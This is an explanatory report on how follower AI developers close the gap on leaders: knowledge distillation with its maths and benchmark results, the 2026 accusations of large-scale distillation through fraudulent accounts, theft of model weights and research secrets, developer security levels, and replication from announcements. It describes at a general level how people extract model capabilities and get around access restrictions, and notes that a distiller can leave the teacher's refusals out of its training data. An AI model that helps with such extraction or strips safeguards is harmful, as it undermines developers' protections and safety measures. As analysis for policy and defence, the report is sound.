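T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose the teacher gives a handwritten 2 one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Those numbers are too small to affect the student's training. At a temperature of 20, the 3 becomes about half as likely as the 2, and the 7 about a third as likely, so the student can learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

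The student then adjusts its own probabilities pₖ, at the same temperature, to make this loss as small as possible:

L = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

The loss is lowest when the student gives every option the same probability as the teacher does.

Hinton and colleagues used a large network's outputs to train a small one to recognise handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test, and the small one made 146 with ordinary training. When they also trained the small network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to treat 3s as very rare, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had learned about them only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

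### Learning from text alone

A language model generates text by repeatedly giving a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary and then picking one. A developer distilling its own model can use all those probabilities, while a customer of a commercial service usually gets only the finished text.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out what a student can do with whole sentences, using translation as their example. Ideally it would minimise

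L = −Σₜ q(t|s) log p(t|s)

where s is the prompt, t is a possible answer, and q and p are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that answer. There are far too many possible answers to add up. But the sum is just the average of −log p(t|s) over answers drawn from the teacher, so a developer can collect N of the teacher's answers and minimise

L ≈ −(1/N) Σₙ log p(tₙ|s)

The student learns to make the teacher's answers as likely as possible. The calculation is the same as in ordinary training on human writing, except that the teacher produces the text. Kim and Rush used one answer per sentence, roughly the teacher's most likely translation. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality.

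Suppose the next word is the capital of Australia. Using invented numbers, the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, and the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The student's loss against all three of the teacher's probabilities is 0.74. If the student gets only the teacher's text, it will most likely get "Canberra", for a loss of 0.69. It learns to raise Canberra's probability, but not how the teacher ranks Sydney and Melbourne. Over many samples the average loss would approach 0.74, so text eventually provides the same information, but much less of it per sample. A student trained only on samples would need about a million of them to see a one-in-a-million alternative once.

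A commercial service may also hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI doesn't show it by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today* that the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning.

### What a student gains

The best public measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller Qwen models published by Alibaba. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company generated 800,000 samples with R1 and trained each smaller model on them two or three times, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The scores are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt.

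| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
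| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | not public | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-weight student has about a twentieth of R1's weights and came within ten points of it on every test. That ratio overstates the student's efficiency, though, because R1 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for any one word. The students were also cheap to train. DeepSeek put the cost of generating its fine-tuning data at about $10,000, compared with $284,000 for the reinforcement learning and other training that turned its base model into R1.

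DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning alone could match distillation in a small model. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME, far below the distilled version's 72.6%.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to turn such results into a saving in compute. On the science test, distillation gave the Qwen models scores that would otherwise have taken several times more pre-training, and on the maths test the saving was more than a hundredfold. Because gains on single tests vary so much, Epoch AI also looked for cases that covered a broad range of abilities:

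- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so this is an upper bound.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks.

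Epoch AI concludes from this that distillation can probably cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, though it describes its evidence as patchy. It doubts that the saving would offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Very small student models lose too much capability, and distilled models may do better on popular tests than on real work, especially work that requires recalling facts.

DeepSeek's result doesn't fully apply to a follower learning from a rival, either. Epoch AI treats it as a case of matching probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on text, which a customer of a commercial service could also do. However, DeepSeek had all of R1's reasoning and, because it owned the model, could generate as many samples as it liked.

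### From copying style to copying reasoning

A few years ago, researchers had good reason to think that the gains from distilling a commercial model were mostly illusory. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests with right and wrong answers, the copies did no better than before this training, and sometimes did worse.

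The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. It also adopted ChatGPT's authoritative tone almost every time, whether or not the content was correct. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15% after training, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

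But the same model's score rose to 27% when Gudibande and colleagues trained it on 6,000 examples that resembled the test. Imitation could therefore teach the model a narrow skill, but it didn't improve the model's general ability. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding more of ChatGPT's answers, and the researchers concluded that imitation is a poor substitute for a strong base model.

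The R1 students learned from about 4 billion tokens, some 27 times the most used in the 2023 experiments, and started from better base models. The content of the text probably matters more. A ChatGPT answer in 2023 gave the student a conclusion, whereas R1's output includes pages of working, with false starts and checks, which the student can learn to do for itself. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 with the same base model after reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved only problems that the base model could already solve given enough attempts, while distillation added reasoning patterns that the base model lacked.

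The older finding still seems right about knowledge. From the largest Qwen student to the smallest, the MATH-500 score drops by about 10 points, but the science test score drops by 28, to not much above the 25% expected from guessing. A small model can learn its teacher's way of working more easily than all of its teacher's knowledge.

The strongest model is also not always the best teacher. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), stronger teachers improve a student of a given size only up to a point, beyond which they make it worse. Lambert reports that the teams that build the leading open reasoning datasets have struggled greatly to switch to the strongest models, and that a smaller, unexpected one often teaches best. A follower with access to the best American model therefore still needs research to find out which teacher suits its own model.

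### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic made a larger accusation in June in a letter to two senators, which Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. It attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, about 640,000 a day, to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

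| Accused firm | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the firm was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by AI agents |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | agents' reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

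The number of exchanges is a crude guide to their value. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calls DeepSeek's share negligible and probably the work of a small team. It is less than a fifth of the number of samples that DeepSeek used to distil R1. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them by MiniMax. Lambert thinks this much could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage. At the same rate per exchange, the Alibaba campaign would have produced roughly 290 to 720 billion tokens.

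Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If so, a follower can start learning from a new model almost as soon as it is public, but it still has to train and test its own model before the lag shrinks.

Other American companies made similar complaints. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs for distillation, and Google reported a rise in attempts to extract Gemini's abilities.

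All three companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic also has policy aims. It supports export controls on chips, and argued in its February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for them because distillation on this scale needs advanced chips too. Anthropic also holds the records of the exchanges. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a Washington think tank that itself favours a stronger defence, calls the figures provider-reported allegations that nobody has independently verified. The public reaction was sceptical too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it trained on pirated books. The complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the exchanges took place.

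Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation campaigns, as Moon (2026) reported in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The agencies named six firms and alleged that Beijing knew. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless. It said that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and that treating it as an attack is a double standard. Chen and Li (2026) reported the statement in the state-run Global Times, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry was right that the technique is common, but the American complaint was mostly about fraudulent accounts and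 breaches of the terms of service, which the ministry's defence of distillation doesn't address.

Chinese developers' own publications provide better evidence that they use American outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though they don't tell companies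 to distil American models.

These documents don't depend on the word of an American competitor, and they make it hard to argue that the practice is rare. They are weaker evidence about the frontier, because a university project using several thousand examples is far smaller than the tens of millions of exchanges Anthropic alleges. Researchers who publish their methods openly also presumably didn't think they were stealing anything.

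### Why reinforcement learning has to be done at home

Distillation mostly helps at the start of post-training, when a developer trains its base model on examples of good work. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model has to make its own attempts at each task. This training makes the model's better attempts more likely and its worse ones less likely, so it needs both kinds. A perfect solution from a leader's model, such as Claude, doesn't show which of the developer's model's habits cause its mistakes.

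Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing. In DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion Qwen model, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. Over 10,000 steps, that makes more than 5 million answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Lambert points out that generating the answers takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that a developer can't buy them from somebody else's model. Reinforcement learning also needs a large supply of varied tasks and automatic checks that the model can't cheat.

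A teacher can still help in limited ways, by writing tasks or grading the student's attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Lambert doubts that this achieved much, because the numbers were small, graders are unreliable, and judging millions of attempts with a model as expensive as Claude Fable would cost too much.

Chinese developers evidently do their own reinforcement learning. Interconnects lists the published training recipes. Z.ai followed GLM-5's initial fine-tuning with three rounds of reinforcement learning, one each for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and agent tasks.

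DeepSeek has also shown that a teacher isn't strictly necessary. R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 77.9% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%. Because its base model might have learned from other models' reasoning on the internet, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on a small Qwen model from August 2024. That was a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so the small model's original training data couldn't have included a reasoning model's outputs. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3%, far below R1-Zero but well above the ordinary version's 7.9%.

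### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a position in between, saying that the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

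Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, takes a more cautious view in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner 2026). She finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thinks this is unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason they follow so quickly. Distillation can help a developer speed up or skip some phases of its work, but it can't be used to take a whole model. She adds that public information doesn't show how large the benefit is.

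Lambert goes further, arguing that distillation is becoming less important. When developers did little reinforcement learning, the initial training examples accounted for most of the improvement over the base model, but now they account for less. He still expects a real benefit when a follower enters a field where it has nothing of its own, such as research-level physics problems, on which American models are far ahead. The timing also weakens some of the accusations, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out too soon after Claude Fable 5 to have learned much from it, although they could have learned from earlier American models.

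*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes this case most strongly. American developers pay human experts, through data companies, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers get similar material from American models because it costs much less, but China has plenty of experts who could write it instead. If that is right, blocking distillation would raise Chinese developers' costs and cause some delay, but wouldn't stop them. Zyphra also distils other companies' models, so the researcher has an interest in the answer. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts a temporary setback, worst for the independent firms that lack the data held by companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi.

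Distillation may matter more than its skeptics suggest. Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, so the true total across all American models could be much larger. Epoch AI compared three ways developers with little compute might keep up, and found distillation more convincing than out-inventing the leaders or reproducing their methods. The people who play down distillation mostly argue from how training works, without measurements from inside a Chinese company.

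The gap in test scores can't show how much distillation helps, because a follower would produce the same curve whether it improved by copying or by its own efforts. No one has published a credible estimate of the benefit in months, and Lambert doubts that it would be easy to measure. The evidence best supports a moderate benefit. Distillation probably saves followers a useful amount of compute and gets them started sooner in new fields, but a developer without a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning could not have stayed within eight months of the frontier by copying text.

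A follower that only trains on the leader's outputs also stays behind, like the pure imitator in Nelson and Phelps's model. A student model with additional training of its own can sometimes outperform its teacher. Lambert's example is a Claude Sonnet model that was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it so well from Opus. But Anthropic could use versions of Opus that nobody outside the company had, while a rival has to wait for the public release.

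### Countermeasures

American developers try to detect distillation from patterns of use, such as large numbers of very similar requests aimed at one ability. Anthropic says it has built automatic detectors for this, tightened its checks on new accounts and begun sharing information with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This is difficult, and in 2023 Gudibande and colleagues judged that the defences of this kind then available often sacrificed too much quality to be practical.

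Toner points out that measures against distillation are also likely to flag honest customers' work by mistake, so companies have to weigh preventing distillation against keeping their products easy to use. According to Interconnects, preventing distillation completely is almost impossible while the best models are on sale, and limits on chip sales are likely to have far more effect. A developer could offer its best model only inside its own products, or not release it, but it would lose revenue.

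The US government has so far relied mainly on accusations and talks. In April 2026, the White House accused China of stealing AI companies' intellectual property. By June, an interagency committee had found DeepSeek to be a national security risk, but the Commerce Department had held off adding it to a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In July, Commerce officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. The September advisory followed these talks.

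Just Security published a proposal to go further in stages, starting with that blacklist and ending, if the firms didn't stop, with sanctions that would bar them from doing business with American companies. The proposal argues that banning accounts barely hurts the firms, so they have no reason to stop, but accepts that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths. Distillation itself isn't illegal, and it is unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets when the developer sells them to anyone with an account.

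Part of the case for tougher action is that distilled models might lose the teacher's safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. The evidence is mixed. The copies of ChatGPT in the 2023 experiments became less toxic as they were trained on its outputs, because they learned its refusals too. But a developer that wants only the abilities can leave the refusals out of its training data.

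Toner warned the senators against focusing on distillation and neglecting other threats. She would rather the government share intelligence and help companies monitor every kind of misuse, and she considers the weights of frontier models the most important thing to protect. A rival that stole the weights would have the whole model immediately, without having to train a student model.

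## Stealing model weights and research secrets

A copy of the weights is the leader's model itself, so a follower that stole the best model's weights would cut its lag from several months to nearly zero as soon as it got the model running. Weapons copying has no close equivalent. Tupolev's engineers had complete American bombers to work from and still needed almost two years to fly a copy.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, describes stolen weights as an immediate capability. The thief can run the model, or retrain it for other purposes, without paying for the research behind it. But the thief would still lack the leader's know-how and next model, and would need its own chips.

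### How many chips a stolen model needs

American developers don't publish the size of their best models, but Kimi K3 is a useful stand-in because Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot's model card gives their number as 2.8 trillion. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, or 2,800 gigabytes. To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. With 141 gigabytes of memory on each accelerator, one copy needs

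2,800 / 141 = 19.9, or 20 accelerators.

Moonshot actually stores K3's weights more compactly, at about half a byte each, so the file is about 1.4 terabytes and ten such accelerators could barely hold it. Neither number of accelerators leaves much memory for the text the model is processing, so a real installation needs somewhat more. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, which reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need different weights.

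One copy therefore fits on a few servers. The blogger scaling01 mentions a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion weights. Even a model of that size would fit on 71 of these accelerators at one byte per weight, and any large state could obtain that many.

Serving a large population takes many more chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, according to the cloud company Northflank. If an installation of that size could handle 1,000 requests at once, a service with a million requests running at any moment would need 1,000 installations, or 64,000 accelerators. A state running a million AI agents would need about as many. As scaling01 points out, in a war it would matter whether a country had a million of the latest chips or only older ones, because chips determine how many copies of a model it can run and how fast.

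A theft would thus give the follower a model as good as the leader's, but would not let it run as many copies. Whether that matters depends on the task. A few copies might be enough to find a serious flaw in an enemy's software, but speeding up a whole economy would take a great many.

The thief would also need time to get the model working well. When K3 came out, the chipmaker AMD published instructions for running it on eight of its accelerators. The instructions covered loading the model and doing a basic check of its answers, and AMD left tuning for speed to later posts. AMD could use Moonshot's description of the model's design. Someone with a stolen closed model might have to reconstruct parts of the design first, so the lag would probably take days or weeks to fall, even if the copying took hours.

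### How the lag grows back

Like the Soviet copy of the B-29, a stolen model starts to go out of date at once. Take a follower that is normally five months behind and that steals the leader's newest model on 1 January:

- On 1 January its lag is zero. On 1 February it is one month, and on 1 March two months.
- On 1 June the follower's own researchers reach the level of the stolen model, as they would have done anyway.
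- From then on the follower's own models are its best ones, and the lag is back to five months.

Between January and June, the lag averages two and a half months instead of five. If the leader keeps its 2026 pace of about 1.8 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap grows from zero to about nine points in that time.

In this example the benefit lasts exactly as long as the follower's normal lag, so a country further behind would benefit for longer. In East Germany the opposite happened, and stolen information helped most in the industries that were already close to the West. The two cases differ in how much absorptive capacity they require. A country needs skilled researchers to learn from stolen documents, but it needs far less skill to run a finished model, although improving the model takes more skill than running it.

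A thief with lasting access who took a new model every two months would lag the leader by only one month on average. But the leader may have a better model than the one stolen. In August 2026, Anthropic described a stronger model that it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A thief with only Anthropic's released models would still have been behind then.

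The follower could also use the stolen model to slow the return of the lag, for example as a research assistant. Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). A thief would probably gain less, because it already has fairly good models and would benefit only from the stolen model's improvement over them. If its research went 20% faster during the five months in which the stolen model was its best, it would do six months' work in that time, and its lag would settle at four months instead of five. In Nelson and Phelps's model, even this gain would fade, since a follower that is closer to the leader has less left to copy.

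The stolen model would also be much more useful for training the follower's own models than one it rents over the internet. The follower could see the model's full output probabilities and the reasoning that companies hide from customers. It could generate as many samples as its chips allowed, and the leader couldn't stop it by closing its accounts.

A follower that stole the weights might not even need to train a student model, because it could continue training the stolen one directly. The weights already include the results of the leader's reinforcement learning, which a follower can't get by collecting answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A follower with good training methods of its own could perhaps keep pace with the leader until the leader trained a new, larger base model. The follower would then have to train one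 too, and the stolen weights would be useful mainly for teaching it.

A stolen model is therefore worth most to a follower that already has strong researchers and plenty of compute. Such a follower might delay falling behind again by much more than the one month in the example, though nobody has measured this. A follower with neither gets a good model that becomes obsolete.

### Secrets that outlast a model

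Another target is the leader's research methods, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. These are techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new network design, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick for running a finished model faster. Stealing a technique doesn't give a follower a ready-to-use model, but the follower can apply a good one to every model it trains afterwards, until something better replaces it.

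One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned the technique before its inventors published it could have made every later language model it built much more useful, though it would have gained no working model.

Figures that RAND collected give a rough idea of how much time such a secret might be worth. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. The compute that developers used to train frontier models also grew about fivefold a year. Together, these trends increased effective compute roughly fifteenfold a year, doubling it about every three months. By this measure, a stolen technique that halved the compute needed for training would be worth about three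 months of progress at the frontier.

That calculation assumes that the technique works as well on the follower's models as on the leader's, and that the old growth rates still hold. It also leaves out the chance that the follower would soon have found the technique on its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate the value of any particular theft. They note that some techniques give an advantage for only a few weeks and others for years.

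The size of a research secret does not indicate its value. Attention, the central mechanism of the transformer design used in modern language models, is simple enough to explain in a conversation. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and much of what makes it work is unwritten knowledge held by the people who built it. AI research therefore only partly fits Gilli and Gilli's account of advanced weapons. It involves plenty of tacit knowledge, but a single idea can be very valuable by itself, which is rarely true of a single part of a stealth fighter.

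A stolen training recipe is of little use to an organisation without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, although such an organisation might sell the recipe to one that has them. Developers only a few months behind the leader probably have the most to gain from stolen methods.

### What Linwei Ding took

The best-documented case of stolen AI research secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents covered Google's own AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but not the models trained on that hardware.

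While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence of that (Reuters, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). He thought the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

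The theft convictions stood. In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

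Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the prosecution's experts said the documents would let Ding skip "huge parts of the design process" for a machine that had taken Google more than ten years to develop. Ding's lawyer answered that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them.

Both could be right. The documents might have saved years for a company that already had chip designers, a factory able to make the chips, and a lot of money. But Zhisuan was a new company looking for investors, and Ding apparently used Google's technology mainly as a selling point. Chhabria found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

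The case is good evidence that having stolen documents doesn't guarantee being able to use them, but it is only one case, and the theft was amateurish. A large Chinese developer could have done far more with the same documents. Competent thieves are also less likely to end up in court, so prosecutions probably make theft look less effective than it is.

The trial also raised the question of how tightly Google had guarded the information. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that some of the contents had already appeared in patents. The jury still considered the documents trade secrets, but if the defence's figure is right, Google had given very wide access to valuable material.

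### How well developers protect their models

The usual scale for judging protection comes from an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers the defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets |
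| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The last two levels matter most for rivalry between states. If a frontier model could determine the outcome of a conflict, stealing it would presumably be a top priority for the other side's intelligence services, and only SL5 is meant to withstand such an effort. RAND judged in 2024 that strong protection against states was "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security agencies.

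In February 2026, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic cited that judgement as one reason it might be unable to meet its own higher security standards alone. It replaced firm commitments with public goals. Its earlier, stricter policy, described in a 2025 report, was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without security measures that kept the risk acceptable, including protection of the weights against theft.

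Under the new goals, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It hopes and expects that its present measures are enough for this, but says it can't guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers. It also expects that the world's best-resourced attackers may one day target it. The company seems more confident that it can keep out criminals than states.

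Anthropic thinks its AI could fully automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target date for a broad strengthening of security is 1 July 2027. In May 2026 it also doubted that networks isolated from the rest of the company's systems would be practical within one to two years. If both forecasts are right, the models most worth stealing could exist before the defences are ready.

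It is hard to compare Anthropic's security with its competitors' because, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the security levels companies have reached are not public. Companies have a good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, but outsiders then have to rely on the companies' own general assurances.

The White House has begun to help by promising to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. This is useful but falls well short of the help RAND envisions for the highest security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies might need government help to vet staff, build secure facilities and check their suppliers, and some of this could take years to prepare.

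Neither of the main public cases of AI theft is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Ding took documents, and the Chinese developers accused of distillation collected answers. This offers little reassurance about security, because a company might not notice that someone had copied its weights, or might notice and keep quiet. But without a confirmed case, the effect of weight theft on the lag still has to be inferred.

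Research secrets are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights on a few well-guarded machines, but its methods are in code, documents, conversations and the memories of staff who need them for their work. RAND mainly recommends dividing up the information so that few people know all of any important method. The lower levels of protection are mostly ordinary good practice, but the higher ones would restrict researchers' travel and communication and separate teams that now work together.

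Secrecy could slow the leader down. If it made the leader's research 10% slower while the follower continued at the same pace, the follower would gain about 1.2 months in a year. A leader only five months ahead could lose about a quarter of its lead this way, so strict secrecy would be worthwhile only if it prevented leaks that would shrink the lead by more than that. The choice is easier for weights, because guarding a file interferes much less with research than keeping colleagues from talking to each other.

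## How papers, open models and moving researchers spread know-how

Followers also learn from leaders lawfully. They read announcements and papers, download published models, and hire people who have done the work elsewhere. They can gain a lot of know-how in these ways, but most of them are open to everybody, including the leader.

### Knowing that something can be done

A developer that announces a breakthrough helps its rivals even if it keeps the method secret, because they learn that the problem can be solved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research project costs $100 million and would be worth $300 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 20% chance of working expects $60 million back and should spend the money on something else. If a rival then demonstrates the result and the company raises its estimate to 70%, it expects $210 million back and should fund the project.

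Once one team shows that something is possible, others may soon match it, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. But Landy had been trying for some time and might have done it anyway. The same doubt applies in AI, where the teams that followed quickly were usually already working on something similar.

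### Two replications

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, and that o1 improved with more training and more time to reason. It didn't publish the training method. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, and several other developers produced reasoning models within months.

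DeepSeek started from a good position. In February 2024 it had published its own reinforcement learning method, GRPO, which it developed for mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and an automatic check gives each answer i a reward rᵢ. Each answer's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its advantage. If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Older methods used a second large network to judge how good an answer was for that question. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves compute.

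DeepSeek applied this to its new base model, V3, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. The result, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% on the AIME mathematics competition to nearly R1's score, but it mixed languages and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples and ran reinforcement learning on the result. It used that model to produce most of a larger set of examples, retrained V3 on them, and finished with more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek knew from o1 that reasoning models were possible, but it still had to find a method that worked. It had also tried grading each reasoning step separately and searching through a tree of possible steps, two methods that outsiders suspected OpenAI of using, but neither worked well enough to keep.

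The other case is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which in late November 2020 won a competition to predict the shapes of proteins by a wide margin. DeepMind had described the design only in outline. Outsiders knew that the system compared a protein with related ones and predicted its shape in a single process, but they did not know its exact architecture or training method. A small academic team at the University of Washington built its own version, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months. DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 2 and the Washington team's paper on RoseTTAFold both came out on 15 July 2021.

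| | Date | Training compute (arithmetic operations) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | September 2024 | about 4 × 10²⁵, a speculative estimate | first reasoning model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 4 × 10²⁴ | close to o1 on some benchmarks |
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | about 3 × 10²¹ | 90.2% average accuracy on the competition's proteins |
| RoseTTAFold | July 2021 | about 1.4 × 10²¹ | 80.3% on the same measure |

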